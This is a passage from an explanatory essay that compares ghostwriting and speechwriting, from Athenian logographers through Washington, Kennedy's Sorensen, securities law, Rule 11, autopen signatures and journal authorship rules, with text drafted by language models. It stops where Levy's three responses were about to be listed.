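# Ghostwriting and speechwriting as precedents for text drafted by AI

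## What ghostwriting and speechwriting are, and how they spread

Ghostwriting is writing text that another person will issue as their own. Speechwriting is the same work for text that the other person, usually a politician or an executive, will speak. The general term for both is delegated authorship. A drafter composes the wording, and a signer issues it as their own by putting their name to it, reading it out or publishing it. Celebrity memoirs, ministers' conference speeches, companies' annual letters and many court opinions are first drafted this way.

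Emily Hodgson Anderson's *What if I told you the 'AI slop' debate was over 100 years old?* (2026) defines ghostwriting as "a paid arrangement in which one person writes under another's name". That fits the book trade, where high-end ghostwriters earn mid-six-figure sums and are usually thanked indirectly in the acknowledgments, as a friend or a consultant. The definition is too narrow for public life, because White House speechwriters have a salary and a job title, and Alexander Hamilton wrote most of George Washington's Farewell Address as a favour.

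Language models, the AI systems trained to produce text that are behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now draft text too, and the obvious comparison is with ghostwriters. How good that comparison is depends on what the person who signs a text hands over when someone or something else writes it. The word "author" is not precise enough to settle that.

### Goffman's three roles

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) made a similar complaint about the word "speaker", which suggests one person doing one thing. Goffman distinguished three roles. The animator, or "talking machine", produces the sound. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say".

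In casual conversation one person usually fills all three roles, so nobody needs to distinguish them. The distinction matters when different people fill them. Goffman's clearest example is the simultaneous interpreter at a conference. The interpreter animates a speech in another language, the delegate on the podium is committed to it, and often a third person in an office wrote it.

A principal speaks in some capacity, as a member of a group or the holder of an office, and often says "we" rather than "I". The same person can switch capacities from one sentence to the next, which committee members call changing hats. So a company's letter may state the company's position even though one person signs it. Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, uses terms closer to blame, describing the principal as the party "socially responsible for what is said".

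Audiences assume different things about a speaker depending on the occasion. Goffman observed that listeners at a lecture take the lecturer to be animator, author and principal at once, someone who delivers the text, wrote it and personally believes it. Few people assume that about a head of state opening a trade fair. A ghostwritten lecture therefore misleads its audience in a way that a ghostwritten opening speech does not, even if both ghostwriters did the same work.

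Goffman built the scheme for talk, though others have since extended it. In *Reframing Footing*, Sidnell takes up the anthropologist Paul Kockelman's suggestion that it might cover all human action. The scheme has two gaps when one person drafts a text and another issues it. Goffman's author both chooses the sentiments and finds the words, but a signer and a drafter tend to split those jobs. The scheme also has no role for the person who reads a draft and sends it back.

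### Five steps from deciding to answering

A finer division follows the text through time. Between having something to say and taking the consequences of having said it, there are five steps:

1. Deciding what to say: settling the position, the facts to disclose and the things to leave out.
2. Drafting: composing the wording.
3. Reviewing: checking the draft against the facts and against what the signer meant, and changing it.
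4. Endorsing: adopting the text as a statement of what the signer holds or has decided. A signature, a byline or the act of delivery normally marks the moment.
5. Answering: facing demands to explain the text, and penalties if it is wrong.

Suppose a manufacturer has had a bad year. In January the chief executive and the finance director agree that the annual letter to shareholders will admit that an acquisition failed, announce the closure of one plant and promise to hold the dividend. The head of investor relations drafts fifteen hundred words from the notes of that meeting, last year's letter and the chief executive's remarks on calls with analysts. Finance staff check every figure against the accounts, and lawyers soften a forecast. The chief executive reads the draft, cuts a metaphor and signs the letter. At the annual meeting that spring, a shareholder asks why the previous letter called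 the closing plant well placed for growth. The chief executive has to answer, even though the person who wrote the phrase is in the room.

Formally, the signer delegates only the drafting and some of the reviewing, but in practice some of the deciding is delegated too, because wording involves small decisions. Examples are whether to write "disappointing" or "poor", and whether to put the failed acquisition in the second paragraph or the ninth. The drafter makes these choices first, and they stand unless the signer notices them. The signer can take back those decisions when reviewing, so a chief executive who skims the letter has delegated more than one who reads it closely and marks changes. Some executives also find out what they think by objecting to a draft.

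Responsibility for a text shifts to other people less than any other step in producing it. Company law, court rules and journal policies differ a good deal in detail, but they mostly hold the signer responsible.

### The King's Speech

The British King's Speech splits the steps differently. At the State Opening of Parliament, the monarch reads out the government's programme for the coming session, including the laws it intends to pass. Ministers decide the contents and the Cabinet approves the text. The monarch "simply reads it out", according to the Hansard Society, a research charity that studies Parliament. By custom, the monarch also keeps a neutral tone to avoid suggesting any personal view, according to the Institute for Government's *King's Speech*.

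The King's speech is written in the first person and refers to "my Government", a phrase that the Hansard Society explains as a reminder that the government is formally the King's. But the monarch is only the animator, the person who speaks the words, and someone else can take that role. According to The Conversation's *King's speech*, the Lord Chancellor read the speech in 1951 because George VI was too ill to attend, and the then Prince of Wales stood in for Elizabeth II in May 2022. The programme bound the government equally whoever read it. Few people can ever have thought the words were the monarch's own, and a 1964 cover of the satirical magazine *Private Eye* joked about the Queen disowning the words in front of her.

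Ministers also answer for the speech. The Commons debates the programme on a motion to thank the monarch for the speech, and when the House carried a hostile amendment to that motion in January 1924, Stanley Baldwin resigned as prime minister. George V's position was unaffected. A king can defend himself completely by saying that he only read the speech out, because everyone knows beforehand that the endorsement belongs to somebody else. The manufacturer's chief executive could not use that defence, because shareholders take the signature on the letter as the endorsement and no convention assigns it to anyone else.

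### From Athens to the law clerk

Paid speechwriting goes back at least to the law courts of classical Athens. Litigants generally spoke for themselves, although the evidence that a law required this is thin. According to *Amateur Litigants, Amateur Speakers*, a chapter from Harvard's Center for Hellenic Studies, that evidence is a single remark the Roman writer Quintilian made centuries later. Most litigants were not orators, and those with money bought help from a *logographos*, a speechwriter. The earliest one on record is Antiphon, born around 480 BCE, according to *Life, Death and Litigation in the Athenian Agora*.

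The best known of the Athenian speechwriters is Lysias, a wealthy resident alien. His family suffered badly under the oligarchy of the Thirty Tyrants, and he seems to have taken up speechwriting to repair the family finances after the regime fell in 403 BCE. *Lysias in Athens* (Viidebaum, 2021) reports that ancient readers knew 425 speeches under his name, of which the critic Dionysius of Halicarnassus accepted 233 as genuine. Modern editions print 34 or 35.

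*Amateur Litigants, Amateur Speakers* describes the services Athenian clients bought as ranging from a complete speech with coaching in the delivery to a "bargain basement" purchase of an outline and a few worked-up paragraphs. Scholars still dispute how the client and the writer shared the work. In 1968 the classicist Kenneth Dover described the speechwriter as closer to a consultant, and doubted that anyone could now tell which words were Lysias's own. Viidebaum sides with Dover's critics because the Greek word for speechwriter plainly means someone who writes the speech. Either way, the jury heard the litigant speak in the first person, and the litigant won or lost the case.

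The first well-known complaint about speechwriting comes from Rome. In 54 CE, Nero gave a funeral eulogy for the emperor Claudius that the philosopher Seneca had written. Tacitus reports in *The Annals* that the audience listened respectfully until Nero praised Claudius's foresight and wisdom, when nobody could keep a straight face. Older men in the crowd remarked that Nero was the first emperor "who needed another man's eloquence". They compared him with each of his predecessors and conceded that even Caligula, despite his disordered mind, could speak. They evidently knew who had written the eulogy, and their complaint was that a ruler should be able to do this unaided, not that they had been deceived. A little later in the same book, Tacitus writes that Seneca kept putting speeches about clemency into the young emperor's mouth, and suspects that he did so either to teach virtue or to show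 off.

The surviving papers from Washington's Farewell Address of 1796 show almost line by line how Washington and his drafters divided the work. Washington had asked James Madison for a farewell text in 1792, then agreed to serve a second term and put the draft away. On 15 May 1796 he sent Hamilton, by then a former Treasury secretary, a rough new draft that quoted Madison's text nearly word for word. The covering letter, in *The Writings of George Washington*, is largely a list of decisions. Washington wanted a "plain stile", with no personal attacks or anything that would invite them. He wanted to keep the Madison passage because two leading opponents knew it existed, and printing it would prove that he had wanted to leave office four years earlier. Hamilton could also start again and let the text "assume such a shape as you may be disposed to give it", provided that it rested on the sentiments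 in Washington's draft.

Hamilton did start again. According to Mount Vernon's *The Farewell Address*, he kept only a few paragraphs of Madison's, which removed most of the quotation Washington had said he was attached to. He also dropped Washington's bitter passage about the newspapers. American Heritage's *1796 Two Hundred Years Ago* describes Hamilton's version as more measured, but also as presenting Federalist party arguments as general republican principles. Washington sent back edits by private courier and corrected the final text down to the punctuation. The New York Public Library holds the thirty-two-page manuscript, *Farewell address*, that he wrote out by hand.

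People argued for a long time over who wrote Washington's Farewell Address. When Hamilton bought a copy from a street seller in New York, he joked to his wife that the man had just sold him his own work. In 1823 Thomas Jefferson was still sorting through what he called "conflicting claims", in a letter excerpted in the Library of Congress's *George Washington's Farewell Address*. More than fifty years after the address, Washington's step-granddaughter Nelly Custis Lewis insisted that she had repeatedly seen Washington writing it and had fetched the needle and silk he used to sew the pages together. Hamilton and Lewis could both be right, since Hamilton composed most of the sentences and Washington made the decisions, reviewed the text and endorsed it. The Federalist argument is harder to attribute, because it came in with the drafting and Washington let it stand.

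The office of speechwriter came much later. Phelps and Pace, in *Judson Churchill Welliver, Wordsmith*, identify Welliver, a newspaperman whom Warren Harding took into the White House in 1921, as the first full-time speechwriter to an American president. His title was "literary clerk". Time, in *National Affairs*, reported that he gathered facts, outlined speeches and learned to "ape the Harding literary style" well enough to baffle the reporters. His job may have gone beyond preparing speeches. Phelps and Pace repeat a story, which they warn may lack corroboration, that Harding declined to discuss Europe with a foreign correspondent and passed him to Welliver, saying "he handles these matters for me". Welliver stayed on under Calvin Coolidge until November 1925, and people still disagreed in the 1980s about his contribution to Coolidge's speeches. The columnist and former Nixon speechwriter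 William Safire credited Welliver with Coolidge's eloquence, and the director of the Coolidge foundation wrote to the *New York Times* to deny it.

Later presidents turned the job into a department. Under Richard Nixon it was called the Research and Writing Office, and the Nixon Foundation's *Writing For 37* (2011) lists a director of speechwriting, Ray Price, who drafted the first and last speeches Nixon gave as president. The convention that speechwriters keep quiet also loosened, and former presidential speechwriters now have a club named after Welliver.

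Ghostwriting is older than the word for it. The earliest use of "ghostwriting" that Anderson found is in a 1908 story in the *Daily Star* of Lincoln, Nebraska, about an anonymous writer who earned $5,000 for helping a society woman with a book. "Ghost" already suggested dishonesty by then. In the late nineteenth century the press had used it for a sculptor's assistant who had allegedly done the sculptor's work. The sculptor went to court over the allegation, and the judge had him model a bust on the spot to prove that he could. The judge also held that an artist may honestly accept some mechanical help, but that beyond a certain point the help becomes dishonest. The suspicion lasted until at least 1953, when an article in *The American Scholar* noted that scholars could use "ghostwriting" and "forgery" interchangeably.

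Companies took up the practice along with public relations, and sometimes hired people who had written for politicians. Welliver left the White House for what he called "an attractive business offer", and over his career handled publicity for the Pullman Company, the American Petroleum Institute and Sun Oil. University staff write speeches for their presidents, and few people object. People object more to ghostwritten research papers, because readers expect of a paper roughly what Goffman's audience expects of a lecture. Medical editors treated it as a scandal when it emerged that writers working for drug companies had drafted articles that academic physicians then published under their own names.

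Judges came to delegate writing to law clerks, typically recent law graduates who work for a judge for a year or two. Horace Gray brought the custom of hiring clerks to the US Supreme Court in 1882 and at first paid his clerk himself. Early clerks did research and secretarial chores. By the late twentieth century, clerks in many American chambers were writing the first drafts of opinions after the judge had voted. The judge then edited, signed and issued the opinion, much as an executive revises and signs a shareholder letter drafted by someone junior. How much this affects the law is disputed.

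Drafting with a language model looks much the same from the outside. The signer types a prompt, which may be a single line or a page of notes with last year's letter attached, and the model returns finished prose in seconds. The signer can then edit it, ask for another version, or send it as it is. A signer who supplies a page of notes has done most of the deciding and delegated the drafting, much as Washington did. With a single line, the model also supplies a good part of the content, and a signer who sends the result after a glance has given up the reviewing too. In February 2023, after a fatal shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University emailed its students a message about caring for one another, with a note in tiny type at the bottom saying it was a paraphrase from ChatGPT. Anderson quotes a final-year student who objected that "you can't be bothered to reflect on it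 yourself". The complaint is much more about deciding than wording, and students might not have made it about a dean's speechwriter. Vanderbilt still answered for the message, apologising and opening an investigation into its own staff. With any text drafted by a model, it therefore matters which of the five steps the signer handed over besides the drafting.

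## The rules that make the signer answerable

Politics, company law, the courts and scholarly publishing each have rules about who answers for a text, and nearly all of them let someone else draft it for the signer. They differ on whether the signer must review the text and what happens if it is false. The rule for political speeches is the loosest and is only a convention.

### Speeches

Ted Sorensen, who worked for John F. Kennedy in the Senate and the White House for almost eleven years, stated the convention plainly at Brandeis University in January 2009. He denied being the author of Kennedy's speeches and said he had only put Kennedy's thoughts into words. "The author is the man who stood behind it," he said, according to The Justice's *The wisdom and wit of Ted Sorenson* (2009). By that standard, Kennedy deserved the praise for the speeches.

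Sorensen had good grounds for saying this about Kennedy. In a 2008 interview with Big Think, he described sitting in the meeting where Kennedy made a decision, then going down the hall to draft a speech explaining it. Kennedy changed some drafts a little and others a lot, and sometimes cut whole paragraphs. By this account, Kennedy made the decisions, did much of the reviewing, and alone endorsed the speeches.

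By convention, a speech belongs to the speaker, even if the speaker did no work on it. Sorensen told Mustich in *Theodore Sorensen*, a 2008 interview, that he had watched senators read out material they had never seen before. He thought this reflected badly on a speaker's intelligence and imagination, but he would not call it plagiarism.

Sorensen applied the same rule to a decision that had started with him. He wanted a contest in space that the United States could win, and he asked people with technical knowledge about one goal after another until he came to a Moon landing. He took the idea to Kennedy, who told him whom to get reports from. "Don't give me any credit," Sorensen told Mustich, because he thought any other president would have laughed at the idea. Kennedy adopted the goal and would have taken the blame had it failed, which for Sorensen was enough to make the decision Kennedy's.

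The rule works less well for books. After Kennedy's *Profiles in Courage* won a Pulitzer Prize, Sorensen faced accusations that he had ghostwritten it, and he swore in an affidavit that Kennedy had conceived the theme, selected the characters, determined the contents, and written and rewritten every chapter. But in his 2008 memoir, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Theodore C. Sorensen dies at 82; JFK's close advisor and writer-in-residence* (2010), Sorensen said that he had drafted most of the chapters and that Kennedy had revised them with a pen and by dictation. He still maintained that the "credit ultimately lies" with Kennedy.

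Three of the affidavit's four claims are about decisions, and the memoir does not contradict them. The biographer Herbert Parmet doubted even those claims. He concluded in 1980 that Kennedy had been mainly an overseer or, more charitably, a sponsor and editor. In Parmet's account, a committee did the research, planning and tentative drafts, and Sorensen supplied the literary craft. Prize judges are partly rewarding the prose, so who wrote it matters more to them than to voters.

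The penalties for a bad speech are political. The speaker can lose votes, allies or office, and the speechwriter can lose a job, but courts don't examine whether the speaker read the text beforehand.

### Statements to investors

In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the US Supreme Court made a similar idea into a test of legal liability. Janus Capital Group, a listed company, had created a family of mutual funds. The funds belonged to a separate legal entity, Janus Investment Fund. Investors in the funds owned this entity, and a board of trustees oversaw it. Janus Capital Management, a subsidiary of the listed company, advised the fund and ran it day to day. All the fund's officers were also officers of the management company, but only one trustee had a connection with it.

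The fund's prospectuses said that several of its funds were not suitable for market timing, trading rapidly in and out of a fund to exploit delays in how it prices its shares. The practice is legal but harms the fund's other investors. In September 2003 New York's attorney general alleged that the Janus companies had secretly agreed to let some traders time the market. Investors withdrew their money, and the listed company's shares fell from $17.68 to $13.50 in just over three weeks. First Derivative Traders sued on behalf of the shareholders.

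It sued under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, which forbids anyone to "make" an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. Lawyers employed by the management company had drafted the prospectuses, the trustees had reviewed them with their independent counsel, and the fund had issued them. The question was whether the management company had also made the statements in the prospectuses.

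The Court held by five votes to four that it had not. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, defines the maker of a statement as the person or entity with "ultimate authority" over it, including its content and whether and how to communicate it. Someone without that control can only suggest what to say. Thomas compared this to speechwriting, where the speaker controls the content even if a speechwriter drafted it, and "takes credit--or blame--for what is ultimately said". The Janus companies' lawyers had made this comparison in their brief, and Justice Antonin Scalia returned to it repeatedly at the hearing.

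First Derivative instead compared the management company to a playwright and the fund to an actor delivering the lines. Audiences do credit the playwright, but Thomas rejected the comparison because the fund and its manager were legally separate and had kept to the formalities. It was enough that the trustees could have changed the prospectus, regardless of how much of it they did change.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had misunderstood what it means in English to "make" a statement. Company officials and cabinet members make statements every day that someone more senior has the authority to control. Several people can make a statement together, and people say that the president has made a statement when a press officer issues it. Breyer thought a court had to consider who controlled the text, who helped produce it and which audience it was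 for, and that on the facts of the case it could find that the management company had made the statements.

In *Lies Without Liars* (*Washington University Law Review*, 2013), Donald Langevoort identified a gap that *Janus* leaves. Liability under Rule 10b-5 requires scienter, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the possibility. If a drafter plants a lie in a document and the signer issues it in good faith, neither is liable under the rule, because the signer lacked scienter and the drafter, under *Janus*, did not make the statement.

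Langevoort thought there was more to the ruling than carelessness. The plaintiffs held shares in the management company's parent but sued over documents written for a different set of investors, who had brought and settled their own case. The trustees also seem to have sincerely believed what the prospectuses promised. But he argued that the ruling made more sense if it covered only private lawsuits. After an earlier decision barred private suits against people who merely assist a fraud, Congress gave the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the power to pursue them. The SEC can therefore still act against a drafter who knowingly helps with a false document. Federal and state authorities had also already penalised the management company over the market timing.

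*Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) closed part of the gap. In 2009 Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker at a small brokerage, sent emails telling two prospective investors that a client trying to sell debt had $10 million in confirmed assets. The client had recently disclosed total assets of under $400,000. Lorenzo's boss had supplied the content and told him to send it. Lorenzo signed the emails with his own name and job title and invited the investors to call him with questions.

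Lorenzo had signed the statements, but an appeals court applied *Janus* and decided that he was not their maker, because his boss had authority over them. The Supreme Court accepted that and still held Lorenzo liable, by six votes to two. Breyer's majority opinion held that a person who sends out statements knowing them to be false, with intent to defraud, can violate other parts of Rule 10b-5, which forbid fraudulent schemes and practices. Thomas dissented, arguing that the decision left little of *Janus*. The SEC had fined Lorenzo $15,000 and barred him from the industry for life.

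*Lorenzo* covers people who knowingly spread a lie. It is less clear whether it covers someone who writes the lie and leaves an innocent signer to send it. In *SEC v. Rio Tinto* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that misstatements and omissions alone do not amount to a fraudulent scheme, which requires something more, such as disseminating them.

### Company reports

Congress set a stricter standard for regular company reports in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer must each sign a certification with every annual and quarterly report the company files with the SEC. Each certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact and the financial statements fairly present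 the company's condition and results.

The rest of the certification concerns the people and systems that supply the report's information. The officers accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and certify that they designed these controls to bring important information to their attention. They also certify that they have recently evaluated whether the controls work, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and about any fraud involving staff with a significant role in the controls. A chief executive may rely on other people's figures but must vouch for the process that produced them.

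A separate provision, section 906, adds criminal penalties for an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not comply. The maximum is ten years in prison, or twenty if the false certification was wilful. Knowledge is hard to prove. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in an accounting fraud, but Scrushy argued that they had hidden it from him. A jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later a judge in a civil case ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

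These duties cover only the filed report. A letter to shareholders that admits to a failed acquisition and promises to hold the dividend is usually not part of it, so a chief executive could sign the letter after reading just the first page without violating section 302. Rule 10b-5 would still apply if the letter contained a lie.

### Court filings

Much of what lawyers file in court is also drafted by someone else, typically a junior lawyer. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, at least one lawyer, or the litigant if they have no lawyer, must sign every pleading and written motion. A court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission.

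A lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The lawyer also certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or are likely to after further investigation, and that its denials of the other side's claims have a similar basis. The lawyer certifies all this to the best of their knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The duty to inquire is the most important part for delegated drafting, because a lawyer who made no reasonable effort to check a paper cannot plead honest ignorance of an error in it, as an executive who certifies a report can.

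The Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that a signing lawyer could not delegate the checking to a trusted subordinate or a partner, because by signing, the lawyer represents that they have personally applied their own judgment. It also held that only the individual lawyer, not the firm, could be penalised. The rule-makers reversed the second holding in 1993, so a court must now normally hold the firm jointly responsible. They also extended the certification to a lawyer who later argues for a paper that someone else signed.

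The same amendments softened the penalties. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, and the court may impose only what is needed to deter a repeat. Judges have used Rule 11 against lawyers whose briefs cited cases that a chatbot had invented. The rule does not cover what judges sign, though law clerks draft much of it and some court orders have contained errors made by AI.

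### Presidential signatures

For American presidents, the decision to sign a bill is separate from the act of signing it. In 2005 the White House asked whether George W. Bush could sign a bill by having a subordinate use an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature with a real pen. Under the Constitution, a president who approves a bill "shall sign it". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) that a president could have a subordinate use the autopen to do so.

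The argument rests on old English cases about agents. According to an argument in a 1632 case, one forest officer could put a single seal to the court rolls with the others' consent, and it would count as if each had sealed them. Later judges treated this as the court's own view. In 1701 Chief Justice Holt held that a person could authorise someone else to endorse a bill of exchange in their name, with the same effect as endorsing it themselves. American courts followed the same principle. In 1830 a Kentucky court explained that a principal is liable on a contract that an agent signed in the principal's name because "in law, the signature is his". The lawyers reasoned that the people who wrote the Constitution understood "sign" in this way.

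They attached the condition that the president may delegate putting the signature on the bill but not the decision to approve and sign it. A president who approves a thousand-page bill after reading a two-page summary would meet that condition. If staff approved the bill and ran the signing machine themselves, the condition would not be met, even if the president would have agreed with them.

Presidents were slow to use the permission to sign bills by autopen. Barack Obama is thought to have been the first, in 2011, when he extended the Patriot Act that way while in France. Joe Biden's staff twice flew bills abroad or to the Caribbean so that he could sign them by hand.

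On his last full day in office, Biden pardoned members and staff of the House committee that investigated the January 6 attack on the Capitol, along with Anthony Fauci, General Mark Milley and several members of the Biden family. In March 2025, Donald Trump declared such pardons void, saying that Biden had signed them by autopen and suggesting that he had not known about them. In *Trump’s Baseless Autopen Claim*, FactCheck.org could not confirm that an autopen was used, but the legal scholars it consulted thought this made no difference. A pardon does not need a signature. The Constitution does not mention one, and a federal appeals court held in 2024 that none is required.

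The allegation that Biden did not know is more serious. Kermit Roosevelt, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Pennsylvania, told FactCheck.org that a pardon granted without the president's knowledge is invalid, but that there was no reason to think this had happened. Biden had discussed the possible pardons in public twice that January. Trump offered no evidence that Biden was unaware of them and conceded that a court would have to decide.

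In June 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the subject. One witness, the University of Virginia law professor John Harrison, explained in *Statement of John C. Harrison* (2025) why such an allegation is hard to settle. Signing by hand is a single act, which a witness can attest to. Signing by autopen takes two, because the president gives an instruction and someone else carries it out, and the signature looks the same if nobody gave the instruction. Harrison proposed that Congress require an official to certify each instruction, record how the official knew of it (from a telephone call, for example), and publish the certificate.

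Biden told the *New York Times* in July 2025 that "I made every decision", but the interview also showed that he had granted clemency to large groups of prisoners by approving the standards for choosing them, not each name. Staff applied the standards, and the autopen signed the result. Biden did make a decision in approving the standards, but the 2005 opinion's condition does not specify how specific the decision has to be. A president could fairly say that choosing the standard was the decision and that working out the list was clerical, but applying a standard to borderline cases also involves some decisions.

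Republicans on the House Oversight Committee reported in October 2025 that they considered autopen actions void without written evidence that Biden himself had consented to them. The next month Trump announced that every document Biden had signed by autopen was terminated. The announcement matters less for executive orders, which a later president can revoke however they were signed, than for pardons, which a later president cannot revoke once they are complete. As of the end of 2025, no court had held a Biden pardon invalid because of the autopen. To overturn one on that ground, a challenger would have to show that Biden did not make the decision, and a machine-made signature does not show that.

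### Journal articles

Medical journals have the most detailed rules about who may put their name to a text. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations that many journals follow, and ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets out four criteria for authorship:

1. A substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
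2. Drafting the text, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content.
3. Final approval of the version for publication.
4. Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

The byline should list everyone who meets all four authorship criteria and no one else. The second criterion requires an author to draft the paper or review it critically, so a researcher can leave all the writing to someone else. A professional writer who only composes the text is not an author and belongs in the acknowledgments. Drug companies' ghostwritten papers broke these rules when they left out the writer and listed academics who had done little as authors.

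The editors leave authors to decide among themselves who qualifies for authorship. A journal that receives a complaint about the byline should refer it to the university or hospital where the authors did the work.

ICMJE (2026), the committee's January update, added a section on AI. Authors must not list a chatbot as an author, even if it did all of the analysis, because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. A human medical writer is also left off the byline, but could join it by helping to analyse the data, approving the final version and agreeing to be accountable.

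Authors may use a language model, but ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* makes them responsible for any material the model helped produce. It advises them to review and edit the output carefully because it can be incorrect, incomplete or biased. They must tell the journal how they used the model, and hiding this may count as misconduct. They should also name the tool and its purpose, according to the general principles in ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*.

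*Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process* (Chigwada and Ngulube, 2026) compared the policies of Emerald, Frontiers, Sage, and Taylor and Francis in late 2025. All four prohibited AI authors and held human authors fully accountable, but they differed on how much AI drafting to allow. Emerald, for instance, did not let authors generate an abstract or a literature review with AI, while Taylor and Francis was more permissive.

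### Authority and review

| Setting | Who must hold authority | Who must review | Who faces the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political speeches | The speaker | Nobody | The speaker, politically |
| Statements to investors (Rule 10b-5) | The maker, who controls the content and its release | Nobody, though recklessness is no defence | A maker who knew or was reckless; a sender who meant to defraud; in SEC cases, people who knowingly or recklessly helped |
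| Company reports (section 302) | The chief executive and chief financial officer, as certifiers | Both officers | Officers who certified a report they knew was false |
| Court filings (Rule 11) | The lawyer who signs or presents the paper | That lawyer, after a reasonable inquiry | The lawyer and normally the firm |
| Presidential bills and pardons | The president, who must make the decision | Nobody | Usually nobody, but the act may be void |
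| Journal articles (ICMJE) | Every named author | Every named author who did not draft the text | The named authors, through corrections or misconduct findings |

Executives, lawyers and researchers must therefore review what they sign, while speakers, presidents and the makers of statements to investors need only have authority over the text. Most of this division makes sense. A speech or a signed bill mainly commits someone to a position, and people can commit themselves to things they have not read closely, as many do when they accept a software licence. A financial report, a legal brief or a paper on a clinical trial consists mostly of factual claims that its readers cannot easily check, so the signature is worth more to them if someone has checked those claims.

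The rule for speeches does not fit the prospectuses in *Janus*, which made factual claims to people deciding where to put their savings. The Court applied it anyway, and that is much of what Langevoort and the dissenters objected to. The trustees had in fact reviewed the documents, but the majority's test did not require them to, and a board that approved a prospectus unread would still have been its maker.

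Even where the rules require review, the only evidence of it is usually the signer's own word. An officer who certifies an unread report falsely claims to have reviewed it, and a lawyer who signs an unread brief certifies an inquiry that never took place. If the document is accurate, nobody is likely to find out that the certification was false.

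## The view that AI drafting is ghostwriting again

Ghostwriters and language models are easy to compare when the text is a political speech. Under Sorensen's rule, a speech belongs to the person who stands behind it, so a senator who reads out a chatbot's draft is as much its author as one who reads out a staff member's. The comparison is harder to make for scholarly papers, because readers assume that the people on the byline did the thinking and probably the writing. If it holds for papers, it should hold for most other kinds of writing, and its most careful defenders have chosen to argue for it using papers.

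### Professor Smith and Professor Jones

Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Without Writing*, describe two professors with large research grants. Professor Smith asks her postdoc Charlie, a junior researcher, to draft a bioethics paper. She gives him the basic idea for the thesis, a rough structure for the argument and some representative citations. She evaluates his draft carefully and suggests improvements, which he makes. She then rereads the paper to check the argument and citations and confirm that it contributes something to the field. She adds her name as senior author, they declare who did what, and they submit it.

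Professor Jones does the same with a language model, also called Charlie. She submits the paper as its sole author, with a statement of her own role and a note acknowledging the model's. Hurshman and colleagues stipulate that the two professors gave the same instructions, received the same draft and sent back the same comments. They argue that Smith counts as an author of her paper, and that if she does, Jones must count as an author of hers. They conclude that Jones is an author too.

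The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The paper supports the first premise by checking Smith against the ICMJE's four authorship criteria. Her thesis, structure and citations are a substantial contribution to her paper's conception. She reviewed the draft critically, approved the final version, and accepted accountability by putting her name on it. The paper treats the criteria as both necessary and sufficient for authorship. If they weren't sufficient, a team could deny someone credit by adding a requirement, or leave a person off the byline to hide a conflict of interest.

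Writing the words down is a poor test of authorship, so the obvious objection, that Smith did not write a word, is weak. As *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) points out, nobody becomes the author of the Bible by copying it out, and one author of a scientific paper may provide the ideas while another writes the text. A rule that every author must write something would also disqualify many people. A 2021 paper in the journal *Anaesthesia* on COVID-19 vaccination had more than 15,000 co-authors, and thousands of people around the world had collected and interpreted its data.

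Hurshman and colleagues defend the first premise only for research. They accept that a poet's main work is finding the words, and that in legal scholarship people generally assume every named author wrote some of the text. Uebel and Hamamra (2026), in *Authorship After Generative AI*, go further and call the self-sufficient writer a Romantic myth that concealed how writers have always depended on archives and other people's labour. They are probably right about the history, but it doesn't follow that the signer is still an author however the labour is divided.

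The second premise depends on the idea that people earn authorship by what they contribute. Smith and Jones contributed the same things and differ only in who, or what, helped them.

A journal could separate them by requiring that at least one named author composed the text. Smith's paper would pass, because Charlie the postdoc is on the byline, and so presumably would the paper with 15,000 authors. Jones's would fail. But the ICMJE does not require this of human teams. It lets researchers sign a paper that an acknowledged medical writer composed, provided the researchers meet its criteria. Jones is in much the same position as those researchers, and her note about the model serves as the acknowledgment. This comparison may support the view that AI drafting is ghostwriting better than the comparison with the postdoc does, because an acknowledged medical writer is still a ghostwriter, though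 one the journal knows about. A journal that rejected Jones's paper because no named author composed it would also have to reject papers composed by medical writers.

By the paper's argument, journals must either accept Jones as an author or rewrite the criteria, which would probably take authorship away from many people who now have it. Hurshman and colleagues do not recommend writing papers as Jones does. They say a journal may have good reasons to discourage it, but "she is not really the author" is not one of them.

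### Contribution, responsibility or a guarantee

The philosopher Neil Levy had already considered rewriting the criteria in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2024), a response to the Committee on Publication Ethics. The committee, an influential adviser to journals, holds that an AI system cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Levy agrees that an AI system cannot answer for a paper and stand behind its conclusions, but he denies that human authors generally can. In a large medical study, the person who analysed the data may barely understand the hypothesis, and the lead author may be unable to assess the analysis. Levy cites the philosopher Quill Kukla's observation that ghostwriters sometimes seem no worse placed to take responsibility for a paper than its real authors.

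He sets out three ways to respond:

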